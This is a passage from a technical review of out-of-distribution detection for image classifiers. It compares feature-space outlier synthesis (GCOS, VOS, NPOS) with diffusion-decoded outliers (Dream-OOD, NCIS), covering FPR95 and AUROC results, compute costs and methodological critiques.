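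The rule controls an outlier's score precisely, but in long feature vectors this doesn't ensure that the outlier is hard to recognise. With 128 Gaussian features, as many as the main GCOS experiments use, the 95th percentile of the score is about 155. An ordinary feature vector reaches such a score through small deviations in all directions. The outlier deviates in only one direction, so it has to lie $\sqrt{155}\approx12.5$ standard deviations out to reach the same score. That score is only just unusual, but real features are unlikely to look like the outlier.

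### Three hundred latents and a teacher

Gao and colleagues' method runs the diffusion process but stops before the image decoder. It guides Stable Diffusion with isolated training features from a large pretrained network and collects the compressed latents. Averaging reduces each latent from 16,384 numbers to 64, and the reduced latents serve as outliers. Training makes the classifier's ID features as independent as possible of both these outliers and the isolated features.

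The method needs only 300 latents, which took half an hour to generate. Gao and colleagues compare this with 10.1 hours for Dream-OOD's 100,000 images. But each latent took 6 seconds, compared with about 0.4 seconds for each image, though different hardware may account for some of that gap. The method saved time by generating fewer outliers. Skipping the final decoding saves little, because the slow part of Stable Diffusion is removing the noise.

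It is doubtful that the diffusion latents helped. The classifier also learned to imitate the large network, and this step alone lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 55.8% to 51.5%. Adding the isolated features lowered it to 48.7%. When the diffusion latents were added as well, the best of three runs reached 47.0%, but the three runs averaged 51.3%. Gao and colleagues cite the best run as evidence that the latents work, but the average does not support this. Without the imitation step, using both kinds of outlier gave an FPR95 of 55.9%, about the same as using none.

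Gao and colleagues' comparison with Dream-OOD is also unreliable, because Dream-OOD's figures came from a different network and set-up. The new method had a lower FPR95 on house numbers (42.3% against 58.8%) and Places365 (41.1% against 70.9%), but a higher one on textures (70.7% against 46.6%). In their own set-up, plain softmax confidence scored 46.7% on house numbers and 49.9% on Places365, which are also lower than Dream-OOD's figures.

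### Decoded against undecoded outliers

The closest comparison is between Dream-OOD and non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS), because Dream-OOD uses the NPOS sampler. NPOS trains on the sampled vectors without decoding them. Its average FPR95 was 44.0% on ImageNet-100 and 46.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 38.8% and 40.3% for Dream-OOD. This suggests a moderate benefit from decoding, although the two methods also use different latent spaces.

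The benefit varied by test set. With ImageNet-100 as training data, Dream-OOD accepted fewer scenes from Places than NPOS did (39.9% against 59.7%) but many more textures (54.0% against 9.0%). With CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD accepted 58.8% of house numbers and NPOS only 11.1%.

GCOS compares methods on near-OOD data, which these benchmarks mostly lack. The table gives the AUROC for tests on digits in unfamiliar colours, unseen dog breeds, defective products and eye diseases missing from the training set. NCIS, the method from *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, decodes its outliers with a diffusion model, as Dream-OOD does.

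| Test | No outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs | Dream-OOD | NCIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit colours | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.995 | 0.929 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
| Dog breeds | 0.884 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.790 | 0.994 |
| Product defects | 0.949 | 0.804 | 0.956 | 0.987 | 0.947 | 0.965 |
| Eye diseases | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.792 | 0.766 | 0.734 | 0.753 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.935 | 0.914 | 0.858 | 0.920 |

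In the main results, GCOS beats both diffusion methods on average. Its five-run means are lower on three of the four tests, and their average is slightly below the single figure for NCIS. The best methods with and without decoding therefore perform about equally here. Dream-OOD did worse on dog breeds than a classifier trained without outliers, so photorealistic images do not guarantee better detection of unseen classes.

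Results can differ more between set-ups than between methods. In the Dream-OOD experiments, VOS had an FPR95 of 49.0% on ImageNet-100. The GCOS experiments started from a network already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the FPR95 was 28.4% for VOS and 27.6% for GCOS. The choice of starting network changed VOS's result by about 20 percentage points, twice the gap between VOS and Dream-OOD.

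### What skipping the decoder saves and loses

GCOS generates no images, but computing its outliers took 0.38 seconds per training batch for 100 classes. With 1,600 batches per pass through the data, this adds about 10 minutes per pass, or 1.7 hours over ten passes, which is less than the 7.5 hours BOOD needed to decode its images. The time per batch grows with the number of classes, though, and reached 3.8 seconds for 1,000 classes. All of ImageNet has roughly ten times as many batches, so each pass would take about 17 extra hours. Decoded images only need to be generated once, however often the developer trains on them.

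Working with features also leaves the coverage problem in place, although VOS and GCOS reduce it a little by drawing fresh outliers throughout training.

The main drawback of not decoding outliers is that nobody can look at them. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina, 2025) notes that this makes a detector's failures harder to analyse, and uses a diffusion model to generate outlier images of single objects for training object detectors. With images, a developer can see when many of the supposed outliers are ordinary examples of a known class, such as foxes. A feature vector can't be checked this way, and there may be no image that would produce it.

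Undecoded outliers also can't be used to test other models. A feature vector is meaningful only in the feature space of the network that defined it, and further training of that network can change what the vector represents. Decoded outliers are images, so they can be used to test any image classifier, including an already trained one from another company.

The outliers in VOS and GCOS also enter the network just before its last layer, so the earlier layers never process an unfamiliar image during training. If those layers give a kangaroo the same features as a dog, adjusting the last layer can't separate the two. An outlier image passes through the whole network, so training on it can adjust every layer to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

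*Know Your Space* (2022) supports this concern with medical images. Severely corrupted training images worked much better as outliers than points sampled from a classifier's feature space, which the paper says offer "limited diversity". The gain was especially large when the unfamiliar inputs came from another type of scan. The corrupted images never passed through a decoder, so the result supports using outliers in input space, but it doesn't show that decoding latent points is the best way to make them.
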